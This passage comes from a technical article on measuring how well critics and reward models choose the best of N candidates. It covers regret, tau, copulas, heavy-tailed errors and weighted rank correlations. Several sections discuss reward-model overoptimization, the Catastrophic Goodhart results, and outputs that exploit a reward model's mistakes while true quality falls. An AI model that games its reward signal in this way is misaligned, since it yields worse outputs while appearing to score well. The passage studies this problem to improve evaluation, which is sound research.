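Noise in the reference values also biases measured regret upward. Suppose four candidates are equally good, so every pick has zero true regret, and the reference value of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the four reference values is on average 0.05 above the truth, because it belongs to the candidate with the most positive error. A critic unaffected by those errors will therefore seem to have a regret of 0.05 on average.

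The bias grows with the size of the pool. The table uses the normal model with a reliability of 0.7. Its values are differences from the pool average, in standard deviations of true value.

| Pool size | True value of the best candidate | Highest reference value | True value of the candidate with the highest reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.80 | 1.96 |

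A perfect critic would have a measured regret of 0.20 in pools of four and 0.46 in pools of 64. Its measured recovery would be 84% in both, the square root of the reliability. Singh and Landesberg both use the highest reference value as the best candidate's value, so their regret and recovery figures can make critics look worse than they are. For example, if Landesberg's labels had a within-prompt reliability of 0.7, the main judge's recovery of 21% would correspond to a true recovery of about 25%. Errors that the reference values share with the critic have the opposite effect, because the critic then tends to pick candidates whose reference values are too high.

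With two independent labels per candidate, a tester can put bounds on the best candidate's value. The tester picks the candidate with the highest first label, then uses the second label to measure it. Selection doesn't bias the second label upward, so its average estimates the last column of the table, which is below the true maximum. The highest first label is, on average, above the true maximum. For pools of four, the bounds would be 0.86 and 1.23.

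A tester can compare two critics without knowing the pool's maximum value, because it cancels when the tester subtracts one critic's regret from the other's. This leaves the difference in value between the two picks, which the tester can measure again with labels that weren't used to train the critics or choose the candidates. Singh's simulator runs did this, and included a random action from the same pool for comparison. With four critics and pools of 64, this requires measuring at most five candidates per pool, which can make careful human ratings or real trials practical.

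## How a high tau can go with bad picks

If scores and true values are jointly normal, tau determines how good the picks are on average. To see why, think of each candidate as a point in a round cloud. Its score is its position along one line through the centre, and its true value is its position along another. The angle θ between the lines sets the correlation, with ρ = cos θ. For two candidates drawn at random, the step from one to the other is equally likely to point in any direction. The pair is discordant if the step goes up along one line and down along the other, and the directions that do this fill two wedges of angle θ. Out of a full circle of 2π, that is a share of θ/π, so

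tau = 1 − 2θ/π

ρ = cos θ = sin(π × tau / 2)

Recall that recovery equals ρ in this model, whatever the size of the pool. The table gives regret in standard deviations of true value.

| Tau | Pairs in the right order | Recovery | Regret, N = 4 | Regret, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 63% | 40% | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 71% | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The five judges that Landesberg compared come close to this benchmark, each with a recovery within six percentage points of its within-prompt correlation. Results from some of Landesberg's smaller tests are far from it. GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but recovered only 2% of the possible gain. On 300 prompts from RewardBench2, a public test set for reward models, the correlation was 0.63 and the recovery was 87%.

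In the normal model, one more standard deviation of score always adds ρ standard deviations of expected true value, so scores are as informative at the top as in the middle. Tau can't test this assumption, because it averages over all pairs and few of them involve the top candidates.

### One candidate in the wrong place

A single misplaced candidate can ruin the pick. Suppose that a critic gives the worst candidate in a pool the highest score and puts all the others in the right order. Only the N − 1 pairs that include the worst candidate are discordant, so

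tau = 1 − 2(N − 1) / (N(N − 1)/2) = 1 − 4/N

Spearman's rho is nearly as high. The worst candidate is N − 1 places from its correct rank and each of the others is one place off, so the squared rank errors add up to (N − 1)² + (N − 1) = N(N − 1), and rho is 1 − 6/(N + 1). In a pool of 100, tau is 0.96 and rho is 0.94, yet the regret is the largest possible. This is the opposite of the case in the second section, where the critic ranked the best candidate first but all the others in reverse order.

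The tau of a single pool does put some limit on how bad the pick can be. If the critic picks the candidate that is really k-th best, then k − 1 better candidates must have lower scores, which makes at least k − 1 discordant pairs. Without ties, it follows that

true rank of the pick ≤ 1 + (1 − tau) × N(N − 1)/4

In a pool of 10, a tau of 0.82 means four discordant pairs, so the critic's pick is at worst the fifth best. In a pool of 20, a tau of 0.80 means 19 discordant pairs, which is enough for the critic to pick the worst candidate. In general, the critic can pick the worst candidate once the pool has at least 4/(1 − tau) candidates.

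If a critic made this mistake in every pool, anyone who looked at the picks would notice, but mistakes in only a few pools are easier to miss.

### Rare false positives

Suppose that a small share p of the generator's candidates are worthless, but the critic scores them above all others. They might be answers that sound authoritative and are completely made up. The critic orders every other pair correctly. Two randomly drawn candidates are discordant if exactly one of them is a false positive, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected tau is

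tau = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

This formula doesn't include N, but the chance that a pool of N candidates contains at least one false positive, leading the critic to pick a worthless candidate, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Singh uses this expression to explain why such errors do more harm in larger pools.

| False positives | Tau | Failed picks, N = 4 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.4% | 6% | 23% |
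| 1% | 0.96 | 4% | 47% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.81 | 19% | 96% | almost 100% |

A critic that misranked only candidates of nearly equal quality could have the same tau of 0.96, but its picks would be close to perfect at any N.

As the pool grows, the critic with false positives makes better picks at first, then worse ones. Suppose that 1% of candidates are false positives worth 0, and the others have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pick is worth 0.99^N × N/(N + 1) on average. This is 0.77 for four candidates, peaks at 0.82 for nine or ten, and falls to 0.52 for 64 and 0.08 for 256. With 69 or more candidates, the critic does worse than a random pick, which is worth just under 0.50 on average.

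Regret measured on small pools can greatly understate regret on larger ones. With the same critic and generator, it averages about 0.03 for pools of four and 0.47 for pools of 64.

### How large a test has to be

If a fraction p of candidates are false positives, a tester who labels n candidates has a (1 − p)^n chance of seeing none of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs to label about 3/p candidates, which is 299 when 1% of candidates are false positives and about 3,000 when 0.1% are.

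Errors have to be rarer when the working system picks from larger pools. For picks from 64 candidates to fail at most 5% of the time, p can be no higher than 0.08%. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, the tester has to label 3,738 candidates, or 935 pools of four, without finding a false positive.

The tester can label fewer candidates by using the critic's own scores. The critic scores every candidate in 59 pools of 64, and the tester labels only the 59 picks. If none of them is a false positive, the failure rate is below 5% with the same confidence, because a critic that failed 5% of the time would pick no false positives in 59 pools with a probability of 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. The number of pools is the same for any N, as long as the test uses the pool size of the working system. Scoring thousands of candidates usually takes much less work than labelling them, and the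 critic's worst errors are among the labelled picks because they get the highest scores.

Such a test finds only picks that are plainly bad. To measure regret, the tester also needs reference values for the rest of the pool, or at least for the candidates that might be the best. Real false positives don't always get the highest score, so labelling several of the top candidates is worthwhile. Those labels can also be used in statistics that give more weight to the top of the ranking.

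### Tail dependence

Two critics with the same tau can differ completely at the top of their rankings, and the false-positive critic is an extreme case. Statisticians describe such differences with copulas. Here, the copula is the joint distribution of each candidate's score percentile and true-value percentile among all the candidates that the generator produces. It fully describes how the critic orders candidates but leaves out the sizes of the gaps between them. The copula therefore determines tau, but many different copulas have the same tau.

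Upper-tail dependence measures how well scores and true values agree on the very best candidates. It is the fraction of the top-scoring share α of candidates that are also in the top share α by true value, in the limit as α goes to zero. It is 1 if the scores rank the candidates perfectly and 0 if the scores are independent of true value.

Two standard copulas differ a lot on this measure. C(u, v) is the probability that a candidate's score percentile is at most u and its value percentile is at most v. The parameter a sets how strongly score and value are related.

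| Copula | C(u, v) | Tau | Upper-tail dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | (u^(−a) + v^(−a) − 1)^(−1/a) | a/(a + 2) | 0 |
| Gumbel | exp(−((−ln u)^a + (−ln v)^a)^(1/a)) | 1 − 1/a | 2 − 2^(1/a) |

Tau is 0.80 when a = 8 for the Clayton copula and a = 5 for the Gumbel copula. At that setting, the Gumbel copula has an upper-tail dependence of 0.85. The normal copula, which describes jointly normal scores and values, has an upper-tail dependence of zero at any correlation below 1. The next table shows how much the top groups overlap when tau is 0.80.

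| Copula | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 51% | 8% | 0.9% | 0 |
| Normal | 78% | 67% | 59% | 0 |
| Gumbel | 86% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A critic with an upper-tail dependence of zero can make good or bad picks. The normal critic in this table is one such critic, and it recovers 95% of the possible gain at every N. Its highest-scoring candidates are mostly excellent, even though the share of them that are also in the same top fraction by true value approaches zero as that fraction shrinks. The critic with 1% false positives also has an upper-tail dependence of zero, but its picks become worthless as N grows.

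The Clayton critic is somewhere in between. As the pool grows, the probability that the pick's true percentile is at most v approaches v^9, which is the same probability as for the best of nine randomly drawn candidates. So with a tau of 0.80 and a pool of any size, the Clayton critic's pick is on average no better than the best of nine random candidates. If true values are normal, the best of nine is on average 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, so recovery is at most 63% for 64 candidates and 53% for 256.

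How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose the candidates are solutions to a problem that either work or fail, and the Clayton critic ranks them by quality. If 60% of them work, the pick from a very large pool works more than 99.9% of the time. If only 1% work, the pick works about 9% of the time. The copula is the same in both cases, but the pick only has to be above the bottom 40% in the first case, while it has to be in the top 1% in the second.

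High upper-tail dependence doesn't guarantee good picks either. With a coefficient of 0.85, 15% of the candidates with the very highest scores are outside the top group by true value. In the Gumbel copula they are usually just outside it, but another copula with the same coefficient could put them at the bottom. The coefficient is also defined as a limit, so no finite test can measure it directly. A test with 1,000 labelled candidates, for example, has only one in the top 0.1%.

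### Errors with heavy tails

Another way to study the top of the ranking is to model its errors, usually by treating each score as the true value plus an independent error. Selecting for a high score then favors both high true values and large positive errors, and how much it favors each depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selection can stop working altogether if large errors are common enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Thomas and Kwa had already set out the argument in 2023 in an online post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. Their model takes a random candidate from all those that score at least t, and lets t grow without limit. The result needs three assumptions besides independence:

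1. The true value has a finite average.
2. The errors are subexponential. This means that the chance of two independent errors adding up to more than x, divided by the chance of one error exceeding x, approaches 2 as x grows. A very large sum then nearly always comes from one very large error.
3. Large true values are much rarer than large errors. For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(true value > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero.

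Under these assumptions, the selected candidate's expected true value falls back to the average over all candidates, which is what random selection would give.

This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far from the centre. Suppose that the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x³. To score above 100, a candidate with a true value of 0 needs an error above 100, and a candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error above 99. The second candidate's chance is only 3% higher, so scoring above 100 is almost no evidence of a higher true value. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the second candidate would be about 15,000 times as likely as the first to score above 10, because it needs an error above 9 instead of 10.

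A critic can have a high tau and still meet all the conditions. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of an error above x is 0.5/(1 + 10x)³. Tau is then just over 0.95. Candidates that score above 3 have an average true value of more than 3, because a score that high usually comes from a good candidate. But the average falls to 0.57 for candidates that score above 6, and to about 0.3 for those above 10. Dividing every error by ten would bring tau even closer to 1, but the average true value would still approach the same limit as the score cutoff rises.

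In this example, picks get worse only when N is very large. About one candidate in 380,000 scores above 6, so best-of-64 selection with this critic would work very well. When errors have heavy tails, a high tau can't guarantee good picks at every N, but the N at which picks get worse depends on how common the large errors are.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors have light tails and true values have no upper limit, the selected candidate's expected true value grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. Light tails here means that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors satisfy this condition, and exponential errors are the borderline case. If the chance of an error above x is exp(−x), a candidate with a true value of 1 is 2.7 times as likely to pass a high threshold as one with a true value of 0,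 however high the threshold is. With normal true values, the selected candidate's expected true value then levels off at one standard deviation above average.

The heavy-tail result doesn't always apply. If true values have tails as heavy as those of the errors, as profits from a trading strategy might, high scores can still indicate high values. The theorem also doesn't cover a language model that grades from 0 to 100, because its errors are limited. But limited scores can still lead to bad picks, because the false positives in the earlier example only have to score slightly higher than the rest of the pool.

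Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but harder to classify for random strings. The other, smaller model's scores for random strings were roughly normal. A computer search for strings with unusually high scores found one that Starling scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but only indirectly, because they concern the scores and not the errors. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

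### Errors that depend on true value

Independent errors can make selection useless but not harmful on average. With the errors and the other candidates held fixed, raising one candidate's true value never makes the critic less likely to pick it. So at every N, the pick's expected true value is at least the average over all candidates. Thomas and Kwa make the same point about their limit in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. They add that earlier work had shown how pursuing one goal can damage another, and that they wanted to find out whether selection could fail without such a conflict.

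So if a critic's picks are reliably worse than random, as some of Singh's were, its errors must be related to true value. The false-positive critic, for example, makes large errors only on worthless candidates. If it gave a large bonus of random size to 1% of candidates regardless of quality, its tau would be 0.98, and its picks from large pools would be average instead of worthless.

*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early paper to measure true reward falling under stronger selection. According to Singh's summary of its best-of-N result, adding candidates kept raising the reward model's score for the pick, but the true reward eventually declined.

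Kwa and colleagues note that this decline conflicts with their theorem for light tails, if those reward models resembled the ones they examined. They think the errors most likely depended on true value, since text that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They also say that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the public models too.

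Even mild dependence between errors and true values can stop selection from improving the picks. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But very high scores nearly always come from candidates in that middle range with large errors, because an error of 10 is far more common than a true value of 10.

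In this example, the selected candidate's expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among the ordinary candidates, those with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high threshold. With normal errors, almost all the ordinary candidates that reach a very high threshold therefore have true values near 1. Kwa and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because the expected true value doesn't grow without limit.

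### What tau can guarantee about best-of-N

Recent theory gives conditions under which selection is safe whatever the pattern of errors. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge picks by their win rate, the chance that the pick is better than one more random candidate from the same generator, with half credit for ties. They judge a critic by its pairwise error ε, the share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, ε = (1 − tau)/2.

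Steps from their proof lead to a simple guarantee. By the critic's own scores, the pick beats a new random candidate with probability N/(N + 1), since each of the N + 1 candidates is equally likely to have the highest score. The critic may be wrong about some of these comparisons. But best-of-N selection makes any given candidate at most N times as likely to come out as a single random draw would, so it raises the share of wrong comparisons at most N times. Therefore

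win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − N(1 − tau)/2

A random pick has a win rate of 50%. The table shows when the guarantee is better than that.

| Tau | Highest guaranteed win rate | Largest pool with a guarantee above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | None above 50% | None |
| 0.90 | 60%, with 3 or 4 candidates | 7 |
| 0.96 | 74%, with 6 candidates | 22 |
| 0.99 | 86%, with 13 candidates | 97 |

The guarantee is conservative because it covers the worst possible arrangement of errors. At a tau of 0.80, it gives no assurance, while the normal model predicts 95% recovery. For the critic with 1% false positives, however, the guaranteed win rate in pools of four is 72%, close to the actual 77%.

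Sriraman and Block's main theorem bounds how far best-of-N selection can fall short, in win rate, of any other way of producing answers. The bound is a constant times the sum of two terms. One is N × ε × log(1/ε), which grows with the pool as selection exploits the critic's errors. The other measures how much the alternative relies on answers that the generator rarely produces, and it shrinks as the pool grows. They also prove that no selection rule that uses only the candidates and their scores can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N selection suboptimal, but they measured critics by squared error and picks by expected true value.

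Win rate counts a pick that is slightly worse than a random candidate and a disastrous pick equally, as one loss each. Sriraman and Block prove that no such guarantee is possible for expected true value if true values are unbounded. In their proof, the critic gives a group of candidates the same top score. Most of the group are extremely valuable, but a tiny fraction are worth nothing, and selecting by score can't separate them. The pairwise error can be arbitrarily close to zero while the expected loss is arbitrarily large. A high tau can therefore protect against frequent bad picks in small pools, but not against rare picks that lose a great deal of value.

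### Weaker selection

If the highest scores are unreliable, a system can select less aggressively. The simplest way is to use fewer candidates. The critic with 1% false positives does best with nine or ten. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score and picks one of those at random. In their bound, the term for the critic's errors grows with M, not N, so adding candidates no longer increases it.

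With 256 candidates and M = 16, this rule chooses at random among the 16 highest-scoring candidates. The false-positive critic would pick a worthless candidate 16% of the time instead of 92%, and the average true value of its picks would rise from 0.08 to 0.82. As the theory would suggest, this is no better than picking the top-scoring candidate out of nine or ten, but with this rule, extra candidates do no harm. Sriraman and Block note that M still needs tuning, and they expect ordinary best-of-N selection to remain the usual choice where this protection isn't needed.

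Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a softer rule that picks each of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp(β × score), where scores and true values are percentiles among the generator's answers. With β = 0 the pick is random, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-N selection. Using percentiles avoids the problem from the second section, where the result depended on the scale of the scores.

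Aminian and colleagues measure the critic's error in a way that depends on β:

(1/β) × log(average of exp(β × (true percentile − score percentile)²))

As β goes to zero, this becomes the mean squared error. As β grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer, however rare that answer is. For the critic with 1% false positives, it is 0.01 near β = 0, 0.52 at β = 10 and 0.98 in the limit of large β. The critic's rare errors count for more as selection gets stronger.

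At β = 10, the soft rule's picks with this critic would be worth about 0.8 on average from a pool of 256, again far better than the 0.08 from taking the top score. Aminian and colleagues also find that softening helps most when the critic is poor. When the critic's top scores are reliable, softening lowers the average value of the picks because it sometimes chooses a candidate that the critic correctly ranks lower. Critics with the same tau can need very different values of N, M or β, so a tester can set these by measuring the true value of the picks at several settings.

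## Measuring agreement at the top of the ranking

In a pool of 100 candidates, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the one the critic scores highest, so the candidate that argmax selection picks is involved in just 2% of the comparisons behind tau. Several other statistics give that candidate more weight. Many of them come from research on search engines, whose users rarely look past the first few results.

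### Average-precision correlation

Tau is based on a random draw of any two candidates. In *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) instead draw any candidate except the top-scored one, then a second from those with higher scores than the first. Average-precision correlation, or AP correlation, is the probability that the critic orders these two correctly minus the probability that it orders them incorrectly. Average precision, a standard measure of search results, uses a similar draw.

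Let C(i) be the number of candidates ranked above place i that really are better than the candidate in place i. Then, without ties,

AP correlation = (2 / (N − 1)) × (C(2)/1 + C(3)/2 + … + C(N)/(N − 1)) − 1

Critics X and Y from the first section both had a tau of 0.60. X ranks the answers C, A, B, D, E, so the fractions are 0/1, 1/2, 3/3 and 4/4, and its AP correlation is 0.25. Y ranks them B, A, C, E, D, so the fractions are 0/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 3/4, and its AP correlation is 0.375. The critic with the higher AP correlation, Y, also makes the better pick, choosing B where X chooses C.

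AP correlation takes its weights from the critic's own ranking, so swapping the two lists usually changes the result. When neither list is the true ranking, Yilmaz and colleagues average the results from both orders. They also prove that AP correlation equals tau on average when errors are equally likely everywhere in the ranking, and is lower when errors are more common near the top. Comparing the two therefore gives a rough idea of where a critic makes its mistakes.

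They tested this on data from TREC, an annual comparison of search systems. To save work, other researchers had proposed judging only the documents found by one human-assisted search and ranking all the systems on those judgments. In one case, this ranking had a tau of 0.954 with the official one, well above the 0.9 at which people in the field often treat two rankings as equivalent. Its AP correlation was lower, at 0.864, and the system it put first was actually the 11th best.

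The formula assumes no ties, but *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) extends it in two ways. One version measures accuracy against a true ranking without ties and averages the result over every possible order of the tied candidates. It suits a system that breaks ties at random, and it gives zero to a critic that scores all candidates the same. The other version measures agreement between two observers, leaves out tied pairs, and is undefined if either observer ties all the candidates. Neither version covers candidates that really are equally good, which Urbano and Marrero leave to future work.

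### Weighted tau

Vigna gives each pair a weight and otherwise leaves tau alone. If two candidates are in places r and s, the weight of their pair is

1/r + 1/s

Without ties, weighted tau is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the weight of all pairs. In Vigna's hyperbolic weighting, a pair's weight is the sum of the reciprocals of its two candidates' ranks, counting from 1. Adding the reciprocals keeps the weight high when a top candidate swaps places with a bottom one. Multiplying them would give that swap almost no weight.

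The places can come from either ranking. Vigna has no true ranking, so he computes the statistic once with each and averages the results. For ties he uses a weighted version of tau-b, which has the same drawbacks as ordinary tau-b. A weighted form of the merge-sort method keeps the computation fast enough for millions of items.

He tried the statistic on five measures of a page's importance, computed from the links between about four million English Wikipedia pages. Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of a page's distances from all the pages that can reach it. Harmonic centrality instead adds up 1 divided by each distance. A page that hardly any others can reach has few distances to add, so its closeness is very high. Kharqan Rural District ranked first by closeness, and United States ranked first by harmonic centrality. The two top-20 lists share no pages.

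| Measures compared | Pages shared by the top-20 lists | Tau | Weighted tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness and harmonic centrality | 0 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Number of incoming links and PageRank | 18 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Closeness and PageRank | 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The tau of 0.92 between closeness and harmonic centrality was the highest for any two of the five measures. It is so high because they agree almost exactly on the 89% of pages reachable from the main connected part of the graph, even though closeness puts many of the other 11% at the top. In the second row, PageRank, which rates a page by the importance of the pages linking to it, agrees with the number of incoming links on the best-known pages. Their tau is lower because they order millions of obscure pages differently.

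Vigna had not expected the weighted tau of 0.65 between closeness and PageRank, since closeness's values with the other three measures were only 0.26 to 0.28. He traced it to small groups of pages that the main part of the graph doesn't link to. PageRank ignores the size of such a group. If a graph consists of three pages that all link to one another and a separate group of a million pages that do the same, every page gets the same PageRank. PageRank therefore overrates pages in small closed groups, as closeness does. The same pattern appeared in a graph of film actors and a graph of websites.

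Two rankings of four million pages reached 0.65 without sharing a single page in their top 20, because those 20 places carry only about 23% of the weight. A critic could therefore reach the same score and still rank the wrong candidates at the top.

Flatter and steeper weights both have problems. With weights that fall logarithmically, closeness and harmonic centrality still had a correlation of 0.91, so the weighting changed almost nothing. With weights of 1/r², the number of incoming links had a correlation of 1.00 with both PageRank and harmonic centrality, although its top 20 shares only 13 pages with that of harmonic centrality. First place carries 61% of the weight, and all three measures put United States first. Vigna therefore prefers hyperbolic weights for large graphs, but he accepts that steeper weights are reasonable when only the very first items matter, which is the case in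 argmax selection.

He acknowledges that his evidence is informal. Wikipedia's pages have no true ranking, so he judges the statistic by whether it matches what a reader sees in the top-20 lists.

### Overlap of the top k

A simpler measure is the fraction of the critic's top k candidates that are also in the true top k. When k = 1, this is top-1 accuracy. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) uses this measure under the name top-k precision.

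Overlap doesn't measure order within the top k, so it can be perfect even when the critic ranks those k candidates in exactly reverse order, as Yilmaz and colleagues object. It can also be too strict, because a candidate just outside the true top k counts the same as the worst in the pool. Random scores give an average overlap of k/N, so an overlap of 50% is far above chance for the top 5 of 100 but no better than chance for the top 5 of 10. If several candidates tie for place k, the top k isn't well defined, and the tester has to average over the ways of breaking the tie.

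Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, offer a more flexible measure. They treat neighbouring places as partly tied, let the user choose the degree of tying, and then compute a form of Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Looking only at the top k is the special case in which all lower places are tied with each other.

### The worst candidate in first place

The table shows how much these statistics help with the failure described in the previous section, in which the critic gives the worst of 100 candidates the top score and orders the rest correctly. It compares that critic with two others. One puts the best candidate last and orders the rest correctly, so it picks the second best. The other puts the best candidate first and the rest in reverse order.

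| Measure | Worst first | Best last | Best first, rest reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate picked | Worst | Second best | Best |
| Tau | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| AP correlation | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.90 |
| Weighted tau, critic's ranking sets the weights | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.60 |
| Weighted tau, average of both rankings | 0.79 | 0.79 | −0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 10 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

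Each value in the first column is 1 minus twice the share of the weight on pairs that include the critic's top choice, because the critic gets all of those pairs wrong. That share is 2% for tau, 5.2% for AP correlation and 20.1% for weighted tau with the critic's ranking. Weighting lowers the score of a critic that makes the worst possible pick, but 0.90 and 0.79 would still look good in most papers. Henzgen and Hüllermeier's gamma, with only the first ten places kept distinct, is 0.98, even higher than tau, because most of the pairs it counts compare a top candidate with one far below it, and the critic gets nearly all of those right.

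Larger pools make the problem worse. With 1,000 candidates, AP correlation for this critic is 0.985 and the averaged weighted tau is 0.86.

Another drawback of averaging over both rankings is that it gives 0.79 both to the critic that picks the worst candidate and to the one that picks the second best. Weighting by the true ranking puts a lot of weight on good candidates that the critic underrates, weighting by the critic's ranking puts a lot on bad candidates that it overrates, and the average counts both mistakes equally. For argmax selection, the weights should come from the critic's ranking. SciPy's `weightedtau` averages by default, but it uses only the critic's ranking if the critic's scores come first and `rank=None`.

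If the weights become so steep that only the critic's top choice counts, weighted tau turns into a measure of the pick:

1 − 2 × (share of the other candidates that are better than the pick)

This value is −1 for the worst candidate and 1 for the best. A tester who wants to go that far may as well measure the pick directly.

### Comparing weighted coefficients

Some weighted coefficients don't average zero for random rankings, so their values are hard to compare. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, shows that this can happen when each candidate's weight combines its places in both rankings. For example, if a candidate's weight is the sum of 1/place in the two rankings, and a pair's weight is the product of its two candidates' weights, the coefficient averages −0.04 over the six possible orders of three candidates.

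Lombardo's remedy is an increasing function that converts the coefficient into one with a mean of zero and leaves −1 and 1 unchanged. The function's shape depends on the coefficient's mean and variance, and on the part of the variance that comes from values below the mean. Lombardo estimates these from random rankings, because there are too many possible orders to enumerate except in small pools.

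AP correlation and Vigna's weighted tau don't need this correction when there are no ties. If a single ranking sets the weights and the other is random, each pair is equally likely to be concordant or discordant, so the coefficient averages zero. The same is true of the average of two such coefficients. A common zero makes it easier to compare different coefficients or pools of different sizes, but it doesn't show whether the top candidate is any good. The correction can't change which of two critics has the higher coefficient on one pool, but because it is nonlinear, it can change which has the higher average over many pools.

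### Measuring the pick

Top-1 accuracy requires the least information from raters, who only have to identify the best candidate in each pool, without scoring it. About 400 pools are enough for a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points.

If several candidates share the highest label, picking any of them should count as correct. Landesberg breaks such ties at random, which can mark a critic wrong for picking an equally good answer. In the main study, 16.1% of the pairs had equal reference values. Counting all the tied candidates as correct raises the success rate of a random pick above 1/N, so the tester should report that rate too.

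Mistakes are often more common when the chosen candidate is only slightly worse than the best one. Top-1 accuracy can't show this because it counts all mistakes equally. In the test where GPT-5 compared pairs of answers that it had given the same score separately, it chose the better answer in 66.3% of pairs with small gaps in reference value and 94.1% of pairs with large gaps.

Regret can show it, but only if the true values are on a meaningful scale. If the labels are grades from 1 to 5, average regret treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be wrong. Pass/fail labels avoid this problem, because average regret is then the share of pools in which the critic picked a failure although a success was available.

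The number of pools needed to estimate average regret depends on how much regret varies between pools. If a critic's regret is always between 0 and 0.1, a few pools are enough. If it is nearly zero except for a very high value in one pool out of 200, many hundreds are needed, because the average depends on those rare pools. Reporting the average regret of the worst 5% of pools next to the overall average makes such failures visible.

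### Trying several candidates

Some systems use the critic only to draw up a shortlist. A programmer might generate 64 solutions, run the five with the highest scores and keep the one that works best. The matching measure is

regret at k = best true value in the pool − best true value among the k top-scored candidates

Regret at k is common in off-policy evaluation, a branch of reinforcement learning. The candidates are policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and the scores estimate how well each policy would perform, based on data that another policy collected. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported regret at k together with Spearman's rho. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Fu, Norouzi and colleagues included both measures in a public benchmark, along with the absolute error of the estimates. Each task has 10 to 96 policies,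 and the researchers ran every policy in the simulator at least 1,000 times to get its true value.

On one of the benchmark's two sets of tasks, the methods that ranked the policies best differed from those that made the best pick. A method that trains a neural network to predict future reward had the lowest average regret at k = 1, but importance sampling, which reweights the recorded data by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, had a higher rank correlation. Regret also varied greatly with the data for each task, so a result from a few tasks may not hold for others.

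Later papers keep the measure but don't always scale it the same way. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) uses k = 3 and divides regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates. On that scale, critic X's regret with a single pick would be 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, compared with 0.67 when the divisor is the gap between the best candidate and the average. One terrible candidate is enough to make regret look small on the best-to-worst scale.

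A short list can protect against a bad top score, but only if the user can tell which candidate on the list is good. The critic that puts the worst of 100 candidates first has the largest possible regret at k = 1 and none at k = 2. With the previous section's critic, which gives top scores to the 1% of candidates that are worthless, the top pick is worthless in 47% of pools of 64, but the top three are all worthless in only 2.7%.

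Regret at k takes no account of the harm done by trying the others. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, give an example with two estimators that have the same squared error, the same rank correlation of 0.413 and no regret at k = 1. One of them overrates poor policies and puts them on its shortlist, where they would harm real users during a trial. Kiyohara and colleagues propose a ratio borrowed from finance, reported for several values of k:

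(best true value on the shortlist − value of the current policy) / standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist

The ratio can also mislead. If the current policy is worth 5, a shortlist of policies worth 6, 6 and 6.1 gets a ratio of 23, while a shortlist of policies worth 8, 9 and 10 gets only 6, although all its policies are better. Any spread counts as risk in this ratio, even when every policy is an improvement on the current one. Regret at k together with the lowest true value on the shortlist would show the same danger without penalizing spread among improvements.

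### Recovery at different pool sizes

If the pool size might change, a single figure for recovery isn't enough. The tester can get a whole curve from one set of large, fully labelled pools. For a smaller pool size n, imagine drawing n of the N candidates at random. The candidate with the j-th highest score is the pick in this share of the draws:

(ways to choose n − 1 from N − j) / (ways to choose n from N)

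The average value of the pick is the sum of the candidates' true values, each weighted by that candidate's share. The same sum with candidates sorted by true value instead of score gives the average value of the best candidate, and recovery follows from these two averages and the pool average. The curve stops at N, and its right-hand end is the noisiest part because it depends on a few top-scored candidates in each pool.

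The table applies this idea to the critic with 1% false positives.

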